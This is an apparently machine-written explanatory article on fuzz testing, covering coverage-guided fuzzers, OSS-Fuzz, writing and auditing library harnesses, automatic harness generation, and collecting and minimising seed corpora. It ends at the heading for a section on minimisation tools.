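# Human expertise in fuzzing: harnesses, seed corpora, input grammars and fuzz blockers

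## How fuzzing works and what people supply to it

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, is an automated way to find flaws in software. A program called a fuzzer generates a very large number of inputs, runs the software under test (the target) on each one, and records the inputs that make the target crash, hang or fail in some other detectable way. Security researchers use fuzzing mostly on code that reads external data, such as image decoders, document viewers and network services, because a crash there can indicate a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

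The term "fuzzing" goes back to a 1988 class project that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin. Miller's group fed random strings to 88 UNIX command-line utilities and crashed more than 24% of them, as Kato, Shirai and colleagues recount in *Raise or Check?* (2026). The results appeared in 1990. A program failed if it crashed or hung and passed otherwise, so nobody had to know what it was for. Fuzzing still has a reputation as testing without understanding.

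Random strings do badly against programs that expect structured input, because the first format check rejects nearly all of them. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in November 2013, got much further by measuring which code each input reached and building on the inputs that reached new code, a method called coverage-guided fuzzing. AFL's community-maintained successor, AFL++, and libFuzzer, which comes with the Clang compiler, use the same method.

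### The coverage-guided loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from a seed corpus, a set of sample inputs that may be as small as one short file. Before the run, the compiler adds instructions to the target that record which code executes. The fuzzer then repeats five steps, often hundreds or thousands of times a second:

1. It picks a seed, that is, one input from the corpus.
2. It mutates a copy of the seed by flipping bits, overwriting bytes, deleting or duplicating blocks, or splicing in part of another input.
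3. It runs the target on the result.
4. It compares the code that this run reached with the code that all earlier runs reached.
5. If the run reached something new, the fuzzer keeps the input in the corpus, where it can serve as a seed later. Otherwise it discards the input. Inputs that cause a crash go to disk for someone to examine.

The usual measure in step 4 is edge coverage. A basic block is a stretch of code with no branching, and an edge is a transition from one block to another. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, which describes the original AFL, explains the choice with two runs, A → B → C → D → E and A → B → D → C → E. Both visit the same five blocks, so only their edges distinguish them. AFL also keeps a rough count of how often each edge executes. A block that runs twice instead of once counts as new behaviour, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not.

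The same document includes a small test of how much the feedback helps. The target was GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits to a file, and the seed was a dummy text file that reached 163 edges. Fuzzing without feedback, for a comparable number of runs, reached 265. Keeping every input that reached a new edge raised the total to 2,070, and adding the tallies raised it to 2,597. The best input from the run without feedback contained the first four bytes of a valid edit list, whereas the best from AFL was an edit list in four parts. The test covered one program with one session per strategy, so the exact ratios mean little, but AFL reached roughly ten times as many edges as fuzzing without feedback.

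In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski ran AFL on a JPEG decoder with a single seed, a text file containing the word "hello". Changing the first byte to the value that opens every JPEG file didn't change the error message, but the decoder took a slightly different path, so AFL kept that input. A later mutation of it got the second byte right, which completed the opening marker. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had produced a valid image, blank and three pixels wide. AFL has no built-in description of the JPEG format. It got that information piece by piece by tracking which branches of the decoder each input reached.

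Edge coverage records where a run went in the code but very little about the values it carried. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a fuzzer that executed a function of a small web server 1,910 times without finding its bug, a division by zero that occurs whenever one field of the request equals 4,312. Every harmless value of that field takes the same edges, so edge coverage gives the fuzzer no basis for favoring one over another.

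A fuzzer also needs help recognising failures. A C program that writes past the end of a buffer may keep running, and the fuzzer would record the run as normal. Developers therefore usually compile the target with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when an error occurs. AddressSanitizer catches memory errors like this one, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches errors such as signed integer overflow.

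### A four-byte example

Many file formats begin with a fixed signature, and a program stops reading if the signature is missing. *Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two versions of a toy program that crashes if its four-byte input is "MAZE". One version compares all four bytes in a single operation, while the other checks them one at a time, in order, with a separate branch for each.

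A random guess passes the single comparison with probability 1/256⁴, or 1 in 2³², so the search takes about 4.3 billion guesses on average. Coverage feedback doesn't shorten the search, because "MXXX" reaches the same code as "XXXX" and the fuzzer therefore discards it.

Against the byte-by-byte version, suppose that each mutation replaces one byte, choosing the position at random from four and the new value at random from 256. At any stage only one change counts as progress, namely putting the right value in the next position, and its probability is

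1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024.

Each stage therefore takes 1,024 mutations on average, so the four stages take 4,096, about a millionth of the number needed for blind guessing. At a thousand runs a second, blind guessing takes about fifty days and the staged search about four seconds. Li and colleagues put the staged search at no more than 1,024 runs because they assume a fuzzer that tries the 256 values of each byte in order.

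The figure of 4,096 assumes that none of the starting bytes is already correct, that the fuzzer always mutates its most advanced input, and that the signature fills the whole file. The last assumption matters most. If the signature occupies four bytes of a 1,000-byte file, a random position is the right one only once in 1,000 tries, and the figure rises to about a million mutations. Li and colleagues say this case is common in real programs.

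The manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer* prints the log of a real run on a three-byte version, in which the target crashes on "HI!" and checks one character at a time. Starting from an empty corpus, the fuzzer found the crash after a little over 1,800 runs, where blind guessing of three bytes would need almost 17 million. (The comparison is slightly generous to coverage, since libFuzzer by default also intercepts the values that the target compares and uses them to guide its mutations.)

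That feature is one of several that also handle the single comparison. Li and colleagues describe another, a compiler extension called AFL-lafintel that rewrites one wide comparison as a chain of one-byte comparisons, in effect turning the first toy program into the second. A present-day fuzzer can therefore get past a four-byte signature. Checksums are harder because they are computed from the rest of the file. Changing any other byte changes the value that the target expects, and getting only part of that value right brings the fuzzer no closer to passing the check. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) names checksums and fixed signatures as the two common problems for fuzzers that rely on feedback.

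A valid sample file already begins with "MAZE", so if someone supplies one as a seed, the fuzzer needs no guesses to find the signature in either version of the program.

### OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to run this loop continuously, for free, on open-source software. Five months later, it covered 47 projects and processed 10 trillion test inputs a day, according to Chang, Arya and colleagues in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). Kato and colleagues counted 1,320 projects as of August 2025. According to the project page of Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, the service had helped identify and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs as of May 2025. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the projects use libFuzzer, alone or alongside other fuzzers.

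Developers supply the build instructions and the code that connects their project to the fuzzer. OSS-Fuzz rebuilds each project, by default once a day, and runs the fuzzers on a large pool of machines. When an input causes a failure, OSS-Fuzz reruns it on older versions of the project, halving the range of versions each time, to narrow down which change introduced the flaw. The developers then receive a report, which stays private until they have fixed the flaw or 90 days have passed.

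The project count overstates how much software the service is testing at any moment. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that around 20% of the projects fail to build, which leaves their fuzzers idle. Even when the build works, finding a bug can take a long time. Kato and colleagues cite an analysis of OSS-Fuzz reports in which the median time from a bug's introduction to its fix was 324 days. Most of that time passed before the bug was detected, since developers typically needed only about two days to fix it once they had the report.

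### What the loop cannot supply

The fuzzing loop needs code to run, inputs to mutate and a way to recognise failure, and it produces none of these itself. People therefore make most of their contributions before fuzzing starts.

A software library is a collection of functions for other programs to call, so it cannot run on its own. To fuzz one, someone has to choose an entry point, the function or interface that receives the fuzzer's data, and write a harness, a small program that turns raw bytes into calls to the code under test. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) gives the example of libpng, a library for PNG images, whose harness loads and processes the PNG files that the fuzzer generates. The paper observes that the harness determines which parts of the code run and under what conditions. Mutating the input therefore cannot reach a function that the harness has no way of calling.

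The harness must also make its calls in a valid order. Many libraries require the caller to create an object before using it and to release it exactly once afterwards. A harness that breaks such rules can cause crashes that are not the library's fault, and the fuzzer cannot distinguish them from crashes caused by real flaws.

The fuzzing loop can run without starting inputs, but the libFuzzer manual warns that this is less efficient when the code accepts complex, structured input. It recommends a varied collection of valid and invalid samples. People can also describe the input format more explicitly with a dictionary or an input grammar. A dictionary lists tokens, such as keywords and file signatures, that the fuzzer may insert, and a grammar formally defines which inputs are well formed. People write both during preparation, and the fuzzer uses them in the main loop when it makes new inputs.

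People can also supply an oracle, the check that decides whether a run has failed. This contribution is the easiest to overlook because crashes and sanitizers provide a ready-made oracle. A sanitizer is good at detecting memory errors, but it can't detect when a program computes the wrong tax and exits normally. To catch that, someone has to specify the correct result, for example with an assertion in the code or a comparison with a second implementation.

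Finally, people diagnose why fuzzing has stalled. A long run usually ends in a coverage plateau, where further fuzzing reaches almost no new code. The fuzzer's statistics show that progress has stopped, but not whether the cause is a checksum, a missing configuration option or a function that the harness never calls.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, surveyed research on where people enter this process. They settled on 44 works, 21 of them from the first 115 results of a literature search and the other 23 found by following citations. They divide fuzzing into five phases. Preprocessing (which includes writing the harness) and seed management belong mainly to preparation. The main loop consists of scheduling, meaning the choice of which seed to mutate next and for how long, then the synthesis of new test cases, then execution. The survey also separates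 steering, where people change what the fuzzer does, from monitoring, where they only watch. It sorts 25 individual studies on this scheme, and many of them count in more than one phase:

| Phase | Studies with human steering | Studies with human monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 12 | 1 |
| Seed management | 14 | 5 |
| Scheduling | 8 | 1 |
| Test-case synthesis | 3 | 3 |
| Execution | 0 | 23 |

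In this literature, people mostly act before the run and watch during it. Some tools let an analyst reorder the queue or flag a promising path while the fuzzer is running, but Yu and colleagues found none that lets anyone change how execution proceeds. They attribute this partly to the tools, since most set-ups require stopping and restarting the fuzzer to make any adjustment. The counts measure what researchers have chosen to study, not what helps most.

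The survey covers little of the analysis that follows a run, since it excludes papers in which people only inspect the final results and treats oracle design as a separate problem. Part of that work is now automated. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that since July 2026 OSS-Fuzz has attached patches from CodeMender, an AI agent by Google DeepMind, to eligible reports of memory flaws in C and C++ projects, although Google engineers still review each patch during the trial period. A stalled fuzzer, however, produces no crashes to patch. In that case, the security researcher who wrote GitHub's article reads the coverage report by hand to find code that no input has reached, writes a new harness or sample input to reach it, and runs the fuzzer again.

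## Writing a harness: choosing entry points and obeying the library's rules

For libFuzzer, a harness is a function that takes two arguments, a block of bytes and its length. The fuzzer calls this function once for every input, all in the same process, and whoever writes the harness decides what happens to the bytes. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) list four duties of a harness: to parse the bytes into typed arguments, call the library in a meaningful order, handle errors without crashing, and release everything it has allocated before it returns.

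### A harness for an imaginary library

Suppose that a C library called pix decodes image files and resizes the result. According to its manual, a caller must create a context (an object that holds the library's settings), load the decoders into it, check that decoding succeeded before using the image, and free every image and context exactly once. This harness follows those rules:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
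    if (size < 2) return 0;
    int scale = 1 + data[size - 1] % 8;

    pix_ctx *ctx = pix_new();
    if (ctx == NULL) return 0;
    pix_load_codecs(ctx);

    pix_image *img = pix_decode(ctx, data, size - 1);
    if (img != NULL) {
        pix_resize(img, scale);
        pix_free(img);
    }
    pix_close(ctx);
    return 0;
}
```

The harness converts the last byte of the input to a scale between 1 and 8 and uses the other bytes as the image file. The image data therefore starts at the first byte, as it would on disk, so an ordinary image with one extra byte appended can serve as a seed. An input of fewer than two bytes can't supply both parts, so the harness returns immediately.

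Other functions need other conversions. Trail of Bits' *harness-writing*, a guide from a security company, describes a harness for a division function that accepts only eight-byte inputs and reads them as two four-byte integers. Arrays need more care because C functions usually take an array and its length as separate arguments. If the harness fills each independently from the fuzzer's bytes, the stated length can exceed the real one, and the function then reads past the end of the array because of an error in the harness.

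Trail of Bits also advises against anything that makes a run slow or unrepeatable, such as logging, network calls or random numbers. The code under test must not call `exit()`, because that would end the fuzzer's process.

### What one omission does

If the harness doesn't call `pix_load_codecs`, pix has no decoder for any format, so `pix_decode` returns NULL (C's value for a pointer to nothing) on every input. The harness still cleans up correctly, and the fuzzer completes thousands of runs a second without executing any decoder. The crash log looks the same as it would for a library with no bugs, and only a coverage report shows that the decoders never ran.

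Sheng and colleagues found mistakes with this effect in harnesses that had been in use for years. One harness for the graphics library cairo called two functions that are valid only for PDF output, although it was drawing to an ordinary image. The calls put the drawing surface into an error state, so cairo skipped the code the harness was supposed to test. In HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, a harness read the memory that held a pointer to the input instead of the input itself. A one-character fix raised line coverage 29-fold.

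Without the NULL check, by contrast, the first input that fails to decode makes `pix_resize` follow an invalid pointer and crash inside the library, which looks like a flaw in pix. Sherman and Nagy (2025), in *No Harness, No Problem*, traced false-positive crashes of this kind in libGEOS, a geometry library, to harnesses from Hopper, an automatic generator. One harness carried on after libGEOS had returned NULL, and another released the same object twice. Others never installed the error handler that libGEOS requires, and their crashes disappeared once Sherman and Nagy added one.

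If the harness never calls `pix_free`, every successfully decoded image stays in memory. Either a sanitizer reports the leak, or the process eventually runs out of memory and the fuzzer saves whichever input was running.

Stale data in a global variable is harder to spot. To save time, someone might create the context once, keep it in a static variable, which persists between calls, and reuse it for every input. If pix stores a colour table from one image in the context, it may use that table when decoding the next image. A crash can then depend on two inputs in a row, but the fuzzer saves only the second, which doesn't crash when run alone.

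Heuse (2026), in *Fuzzing Made Easy #5*, describes a fault in the server harness for Mbed TLS, a library that implements the TLS encryption protocol used on the web. The harness keeps the server's certificate in a static variable. It loads the certificate only on the first input but frees it after every input, so the server has an empty certificate from the second input onwards. A connection that needs the certificate can therefore succeed only once per process. The fault is easy to miss because the harness still runs and finds new coverage.

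A harness can also omit any check on the library's answers. Heuse, who is one of the authors of AFL++, notes that none of the TLS and certificate harnesses in the main Mbed TLS repository tests a single logical property, so a parser that accepts a forbidden certificate passes. He proposes several oracles that the harness itself could contain:

- After parsing, every field must lie within the bytes of the certificate it came from.
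- If the library loads a stored session, saves it, loads the saved copy and saves that, the two saved versions must match.
- Mbed TLS and OpenSSL should agree on whether a certificate is well formed. A disagreement is a case for someone to examine, since the two libraries may legitimately differ in strictness.

### Choosing entry points

A large library has far more entry points than anyone can fuzz at once. Mbed TLS exposed about 265 public functions in the build that Heuse examined, and many of them only set options or return stored values. He argues that the practical question is what to fuzz first, and he starts from a trust model, a written list of the data an attacker can influence. For Mbed TLS, this includes all data received over the network, including the other side's certificates, and in many deployments certificate files from outside. The application's own settings and private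 key are trusted. The trust model rules out functions that never receive untrusted data.

The next step is to follow the untrusted data to operations where a mistake would do damage: a memory copy or allocation whose size comes from the input, an array index taken from the input, or arithmetic that can overflow. Sheng and colleagues use a score for the same purpose:

danger(f) = Σ unsafe(g) / d(f, g)

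The sum runs over the functions g that f can reach within 20 calls. unsafe(g) counts the pointer accesses and memory operations in g, and d(f, g) is the number of calls on the shortest path from f to g. Six such operations in a function one call away add 6 to the score, but three calls away they add only 2. Dividing by d(f, g) favours code that a fuzzer can reach without good seeds. Sheng and colleagues don't rank by the score alone, because it gives large, complicated functions higher values than simpler ones that matter more for security.

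The checks on the path to a dangerous operation matter as much as the path's length. Mbed TLS parses a certificate before it verifies the signature, so even a forged certificate reaches the parser, and Heuse ranks certificate parsing first. A session ticket, by contrast, is an encrypted record that lets a client resume an earlier connection, and Mbed TLS decrypts it with a key that only the server holds. Almost every mutated ticket fails authentication, so fuzzing hardly tests the code that reads the decrypted contents, even though the ticket function calls that code directly.

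A harness could call that inner code directly, since it is a public function. But a remote client can't choose what a valid ticket contains, so a crash found this way would not show that an ordinary client could attack the server, though it would matter if someone corrupted the server's stored sessions. Heuse's rule is to start as deep in the code as possible while passing only values that a real input could produce at that point. Anyone who breaks the rule has to show, for each crash, that some real input can trigger it.

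Harness writers also have to decide how much one harness should cover. Heuse wants at least one large harness that drives the target from end to end, because many bugs come from the interaction of successive stages. In his analysis, the Mbed TLS server harness could reach 1,785 of roughly 2,660 functions, while each of the four parser harnesses could reach 900 to 940. These figures count functions that lie on some possible path through the code, so they are upper limits on what the fuzzer will execute. The server harness stalls where encryption begins, and he recommends adding focused harnesses for the code behind such barriers.

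For most targets, Trail of Bits' advice to write narrow harnesses is compatible with Heuse's advice to write a large one. Trail of Bits' example of what to avoid is a harness that tests both PNG images and the TCP network protocol. Combining these gains nothing, because an input that is interesting for one is useless for the other. Heuse's large harness follows a single input through consecutive stages of the same program.

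### Four principles of a correct harness

Much of this advice is craft knowledge, which Sheng and colleagues restate as four conditions that a harness should meet before fuzzing begins. In their notation, H is the harness, b₁ to b_N are the inputs it processes in sequence, and T(b) is the list of library calls, with their arguments, that H makes on input b.

Logic correctness (P1) concerns the harness's own code. Imagine replaying each list of calls in a fresh process, without the harness. If none of the replays crashes, the harness must not fail on the whole series either:

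no T(bᵢ) crashes when replayed alone ⟹ H(b₁); H(b₂); …; H(b_N) does not fail

A harness that copies each input into a buffer and never frees the buffer violates this condition, because the process leaks memory even though the library calls are harmless.

API protocol compliance (P2) concerns the library's rules of use. (An API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs.) For every function f that the harness calls, take T(b) and keep only the calls that bear on f, such as its setup and cleanup. That sequence must belong to L(P_f), the set of sequences that the rules for f allow:

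T(b)|deps(f) ∈ L(P_f)

For `pix_decode`, the set includes the sequence "create context, load decoders, decode, free image, close context" but not the same sequence without "load decoders". The condition applies whether or not anything crashes, so it also covers omissions that only keep the fuzzer from reaching some code.

Security boundary respect (P3) requires that if the harness causes a crash, some harness that uses only public functions and follows the library's rules could also cause a crash at the same place in the code. The library's own checks would have prevented any crash that fails this test.

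Entry point adequacy (P4) requires that every function e that receives the fuzzer's bytes leads to the core functions C under test, and that unsafe operations lie within its reach:

e ⇝ C and danger(e) > 0

The arrow means that some chain of calls connects the two. A harness that only asked pix for its version number would fail.

No tool can check P1 and P2 completely. Both apply to every possible input, but testing can try only a finite number, and no general procedure can settle such questions from source code alone. Stale globals are a further problem for P1. If the context passed to `pix_decode` contains leftovers from earlier inputs, a fresh process has no equivalent argument to replay, and the formula doesn't apply. P2 is also hard to check because hardly any library has a full written statement of L(P_f). The rules are scattered across header files, comments, examples and the way existing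 callers use the library.

Sheng and colleagues therefore approximate the two principles with 16 narrower checks, such as "no memory leak on any exit path" and "setup before use". For 12 of them, a language-model agent can write an input designed to expose a violation and run it under a sanitizer or a debugger. The other four rely on reading the source or tracing its calls. A harness that passes may still have errors that none of these attempts exposed.

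### An audit of 586 harnesses

Sheng and colleagues built the principles into QuartetFuzz, a system that uses language models to write harnesses. They also applied P1 and P2 to 586 human-written harnesses from 70 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, favouring popular projects with recent activity. They left out P3 and P4 because a library's own developers may have good reasons to call internal functions.

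The agent examined each harness, tried to repair any violation and ran the old and new versions for 60 seconds each. It proposed a repair only if coverage was no worse, and it dropped the case after five failed attempts. It found violations in 53 harnesses (9.0%) in 28 projects. By publication, maintainers had confirmed 45 of the violations and fixed 35. Fourteen of the 53 harnesses had also caused false-positive crashes.

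The best-known library on the list is OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption. One of its harnesses made calls in the wrong order. Correcting the order exposed a stack over-read (a read past the end of a temporary buffer) in OpenSSL's implementation of the old DES cipher. The flaw was more than 25 years old. The faulty harness kept continuous fuzzing from finding it, but can't explain why it went unnoticed for most of that time, because OSS-Fuzz only started in 2016. Adding a missing call to a harness for tidy-html5, an HTML-cleaning library, also exposed a memory leak.

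Human authors did well in the audit overall. The agent found nothing wrong with about nine harnesses in ten, and misunderstandings of the library accounted for a minority of the mistakes it did find. Of the 35 harnesses that maintainers fixed, 29 had an error in their own logic and 13 broke one of the library's rules, with seven doing both. For human authors, Sheng and colleagues' own counts don't support their claim that rule-breaking is the dominant failure of both humans and machines. In Sherman and Nagy's direct comparison with an automated tool, Hopper, developer-written harnesses found 11 new bugs and produced no false positives, while Hopper found 10 new bugs and produced 54 false positives.

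The true share of faulty harnesses is probably higher than 9%. The sampled projects were well kept, and their harnesses had already run for years, long enough for obvious errors to surface. The agent also discarded anything it couldn't repair. It reported no violations in Mbed TLS's eight harnesses, so it missed the certificate error that Heuse described in one of them, unless Heuse and the agent examined different versions. Of the 70 projects, 28 had at least one faulty harness.

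### Generating harnesses from callers or by trial and error

Writing harnesses by hand takes time, and researchers were automating it well before language models could write usable code. The simplest approach reads only the list of arguments that each function takes. Kelly, Treude and Murray (2019), in *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases*, tried this on one module of a company's vehicle-communication software. They compared three sets of harnesses, each with ten hours of fuzzing in total, repeated five times:

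| Harnesses | Developer time | Average bugs reported | False positives among bugs inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66, fully automatic | none | 93.6 | 11 of 15 |
| 6, generated from a developer's annotations | 5 minutes | 9.8 | 4 of 13 |
| 1, handmade, with a seed corpus | 90 minutes | 4.8 | 0 of 5 |

Most of the false positives in the automatic set came from array lengths that didn't match the arrays. The annotations let a developer who knew the code supply this information, for instance that one argument is the length of another. If the 15 inspected bugs are typical of the 102 distinct ones in the automatic set, that set still contained about 27 genuine bugs, more than the others found. But finding them would have meant sorting through all 102 reports, and Kelly and colleagues judged the annotated version the best use of a developer's time.

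Google's FUDGE system (Babić, Bucur and colleagues, 2019) takes the missing information from programs that already use the library. It searches Google's code for functions that pass a block of bytes to the library, and extracts the library calls and the statements they depend on. Where an extracted statement refers to something outside the library, FUDGE inserts a placeholder and later fills it with a constant or with bytes from the fuzzer. This yields several candidate harnesses per excerpt. FUDGE builds and runs them, discards those that crash immediately, and shows developers the rest, along with the coverage each one reached.

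FUDGE generated one harness from code in Ogre, a 3D graphics engine that loads pictures through the FreeImage library. The harness soon ran out of memory because it returned without closing a memory object whenever decoding failed. The Ogre code printed in the paper has the same omission. This does little harm in a graphics engine, which rarely loads a damaged picture, but a fuzzer produces damaged pictures constantly. A person repaired the harness in a few minutes before adding it to OSS-Fuzz. FUDGE generated thousands of harnesses in total. Developers adopted more than 200 of them, which led to over 150 bug fixes.

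FuzzGen also learns from existing programs, analyzing a whole system to infer how a library's functions fit together. *FuzzGen* (Ispoglou, Austin and colleagues, 2020) reports 17 new vulnerabilities and average coverage of 54.94%, an improvement of 6.94% over manually written fuzzers. Both systems depend on the callers they can find, but a new library may have none, and the callers of an old one may use only a few of its functions.

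OGHarn, the generator that Sherman and Nagy built, needs no callers. It reads the library's header files, which list the available functions and their types, and assembles harnesses by trial and error. After every added call or argument, it applies three tests:

1. The harness must compile.
2. It must run without a crash on a handful of sample files, some valid and some malformed, and valid files must not trigger error messages.
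3. Valid files must reach more of the library's code than malformed ones, and at least one valid file must reach different code from the others.

The third test catches harnesses that run smoothly without doing anything, like the pix harness without its decoders. OGHarn also inserts a check after each call that returns a result. The search wastes most of its attempts but needs few resources. For libGEOS, it kept 550 changes in 24 hours and threw away 338,161.

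Across 20 libraries, OGHarn's harnesses found 41 new bugs with no false positives and reached a median of 14% more code than the developers' harnesses. The developers' harnesses found 11 bugs, but this comparison overstates OGHarn's advantage. Four of the libraries, which account for 15 of the 41 bugs, had no developer-written harness. The existing harnesses had also been running on OSS-Fuzz, so they had fewer undiscovered bugs left to find. On two small libraries, Zlib and PCRE2, OGHarn reached less than half as much code as the developers' harnesses did.

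According to Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), generators that combine calls freely misuse the library and report false bugs, while generators that copy existing code repeat the ways that code already uses the library. OGHarn reduces the misuse by discarding doubtful harnesses, but this also lowers coverage, and it reached a median of 0.69 times as much code as Hopper. Its second test also rejects a harness whenever a sample file causes a crash, even if a real bug caused the crash.

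Other limits come from rules that header files don't contain. OGHarn finds setup functions by looking for "init" in their names, and inserts at most one per harness. Of the 77 C libraries in OSS-Fuzz that need a setup call, 71 follow that naming pattern. OGHarn can't fill in complex data structures unless the library has a function that creates them, which rules out libpng, among others. It also can't handle most network server libraries, because their setup takes several calls in the right order; the human-written harness for the web server nginx makes ten such calls.

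## Seed corpora: collecting and minimising the starting inputs

A harness gives the fuzzer a way into the code, and the seed corpus determines where its search starts. Starting from almost nothing is slow. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air*, AFL took six hours to build a blank JPEG. An ordinary JPEG photograph already has the structure that AFL had to discover, plus a full picture and the camera's metadata.

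### What a seed carries

Seeds let a fuzzer work on a format without a built-in description of it. *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, 2021) quotes Firefox developers, who explain that good samples carry a lot of meaning that nobody then has to program into the fuzzer. The developers add that the fuzzer has more work to do wherever the samples leave part of the program uncovered.

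Herrera and colleagues' fuzzing targets included FreeType, a library that draws fonts. Some of its code runs only for a composite glyph, a character assembled from other characters, such as an "é" made from an "e" and an accent. Starting from an empty file, neither AFL nor AFL++ produced a valid composite glyph in 18 hours. Starting from the two fonts supplied with the benchmark, they took between six and seven hours on average to produce one. With a collection of fonts from the web, they reached the code before any mutation, because some of those fonts already had composite glyphs.

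The same researchers also repeated an experiment from the REDQUEEN paper that fuzzed readelf, a utility that prints the structure of ELF files (the format of Linux programs). The original experiment started every fuzzer from an "uninformed" seed, a string of assorted printable characters, and AFLFast, a variant of AFL with a different rule for choosing which seed to mutate, did very badly. The researchers ran each combination five times for ten hours. AFLFast again covered less than 1% of readelf's code from the uninformed seed, but it covered about 38% from a single valid ELF file. AFL++, which can also track the values that the target compares, was still ahead of it by around 15%, but much of AFLFast's apparent weakness had come from the seed.

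Herrera and colleagues then replaced the single file with 366 files selected from 104,737. AFLFast gained almost nothing, whereas AFL++ rose to about 60%. One valid file was therefore enough to get past readelf's initial checks, but how much additional files helped depended on the fuzzer.

### Collecting seeds

Isosceles' *How to Build a Fuzzing Corpus*, by Ben Hawkes, describes three ways to get seeds. Hawkes, who learned to build corpora at Google, says that making a corpus is easy but making a good one is relatively hard.

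People can make seed files themselves, by running a command-line converter with every combination of options or by working through the menus of an authoring program. The reasoning is that if a feature of the format has a security bug, some tool probably writes files with that feature. Ideally, they would use every available tool, since different implementations write different files. Someone has to find the tools and work out which options matter, then repeat this for each new format. Hawkes used this method only once or twice, when it was easy to automate.

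Test suites and bug reports are another source of seeds. Some projects have test suites with a wide range of unusual files. Bug reports supply fewer files, but these have often already made the program misbehave. The skill here is knowing which related projects have files worth borrowing.

Google's standard way to collect seeds was to crawl the web. Outsiders can use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and files. Its index records both the detected type of each file and the type that the web server declared, and Hawkes recommends searching by the detected type. The archive cuts files off at one megabyte, so larger ones are unusable, but he considers this a small loss because mutations of a large file are more likely to land on parts that don't matter.

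A crawl still involves choices about where to look. Herrera and colleagues crawled the web for 72 hours per file type and gathered 2.9 million files in 14 formats. After they removed duplicates and files over 300 KiB, about a million remained. They took OGG audio files partly from old video games. TIFF images were so rare that the researchers produced 40% of theirs by converting other images. Even a very large collection can lack useful inputs for a particular target. For PHP's parser of EXIF data (the metadata cameras attach to photographs), 120,000 JPEG files from the web were no more useful than two, because their metadata varied so little.

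A language model can take over some of this work. In *SeedAIchemy*, Wen, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) had a model write search terms for particular features of a format, such as PNG images with embedded location data, and for bug reports with attached files. Their tool collects files for up to an hour and costs a few cents per corpus. They tested it on Magma, a benchmark that puts known bugs back into current versions of real programs, with ten 24-hour runs of AFL++ per target. Across the benchmark, AFL++ triggered an average of 19.9 bugs when it started from one sample file, 33.9 with the automatically collected corpus and 35.3 with the hand-curated corpus that comes with Magma. The fuzzer and harnesses were the same throughout, so the automatically collected seeds alone raised the number of bugs by about 70%.

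When Herrera and colleagues examined OSS-Fuzz, only 135 of its 363 projects (37%) supplied any seeds. Those 135 projects supplied a mean of 1,083 seeds each, but the median was 36. The largest corpus, with 62,726 files, belonged to Suricata, a program that monitors networks for intrusions. About half of these files were exact copies of others, and removing the copies left 31,234. The researchers then removed every file that added no coverage, which left 145.

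### Minimisation as a set-cover problem

Redundant seeds waste time because the fuzzer has to run each of them at least once and may mutate hundreds of files that all exercise the same code. Corpus minimisation replaces a large collection with a small subset that reaches the same code.

To state this as a mathematical problem, represent each seed by the set of edges it reaches. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be these sets and let U be their union, that is, all the edges that the whole collection reaches. The task is to find the smallest selection C of seeds for which

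⋃ Sᵢ (over all i in C) = U.

Finding the fewest seeds that preserve the full corpus's coverage is the minimum set cover problem. A weighted version assigns each seed a weight, such as its file size, and minimises the total weight instead of the number of seeds. Both versions are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

Suppose that five image files reach eight edges of a decoder, leaving aside the edges that all five have in common. The files are listed from smallest to largest:

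| Seed | Edges reached |
|---|---|
| D | 3, 7 |
| E | 4, 6 |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |

A greedy algorithm repeatedly takes the seed that reaches the most edges not yet covered:

1. It takes C, which covers five edges and leaves 4, 7 and 8.
2. B would add two of these (7 and 8), while A, D and E would add one each, so it takes B.
3. Only edge 4 is left. A and E both reach it, and the algorithm takes E because it is smaller.

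The greedy algorithm picks C, B and E, but A and B alone cover all eight edges. It missed this pair because C looked best at the first step. No other pair works, since only B reaches edge 8 and only A reaches all four edges that B misses.

libFuzzer's default method is simpler still. According to Koutsouridis (2021), in *Generating a Tiny Corpus with Greedy Set Cover Minimization*, it goes through the files once, from smallest to largest, and keeps each file that adds anything new. In the example, it would keep D, E, A and B and discard only C. Koutsouridis added a greedy option to libFuzzer and tried it on 101,633 inputs for jq, a program that processes JSON data. The default method kept 679 files. The greedy option kept roughly 60% fewer and took 21 seconds longer, on top of about five and a half minutes, although the files it kept were 1.8 times as large on average.

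The greedy algorithm also comes with a guarantee, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RandSet*, state. If there are m edges to cover, the greedy selection is at most H(m) times as large as the smallest possible one, where

H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For eight edges, H(8) is about 2.72. The optimum in the example is two seeds, so the greedy algorithm can select at most five. H(m) grows roughly as the natural logarithm of m, and is about 9.4 for the 6,683 coverage features in the jq corpus. Guaranteeing a substantially better factor for every case is NP-hard.

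### Three minimisation tools

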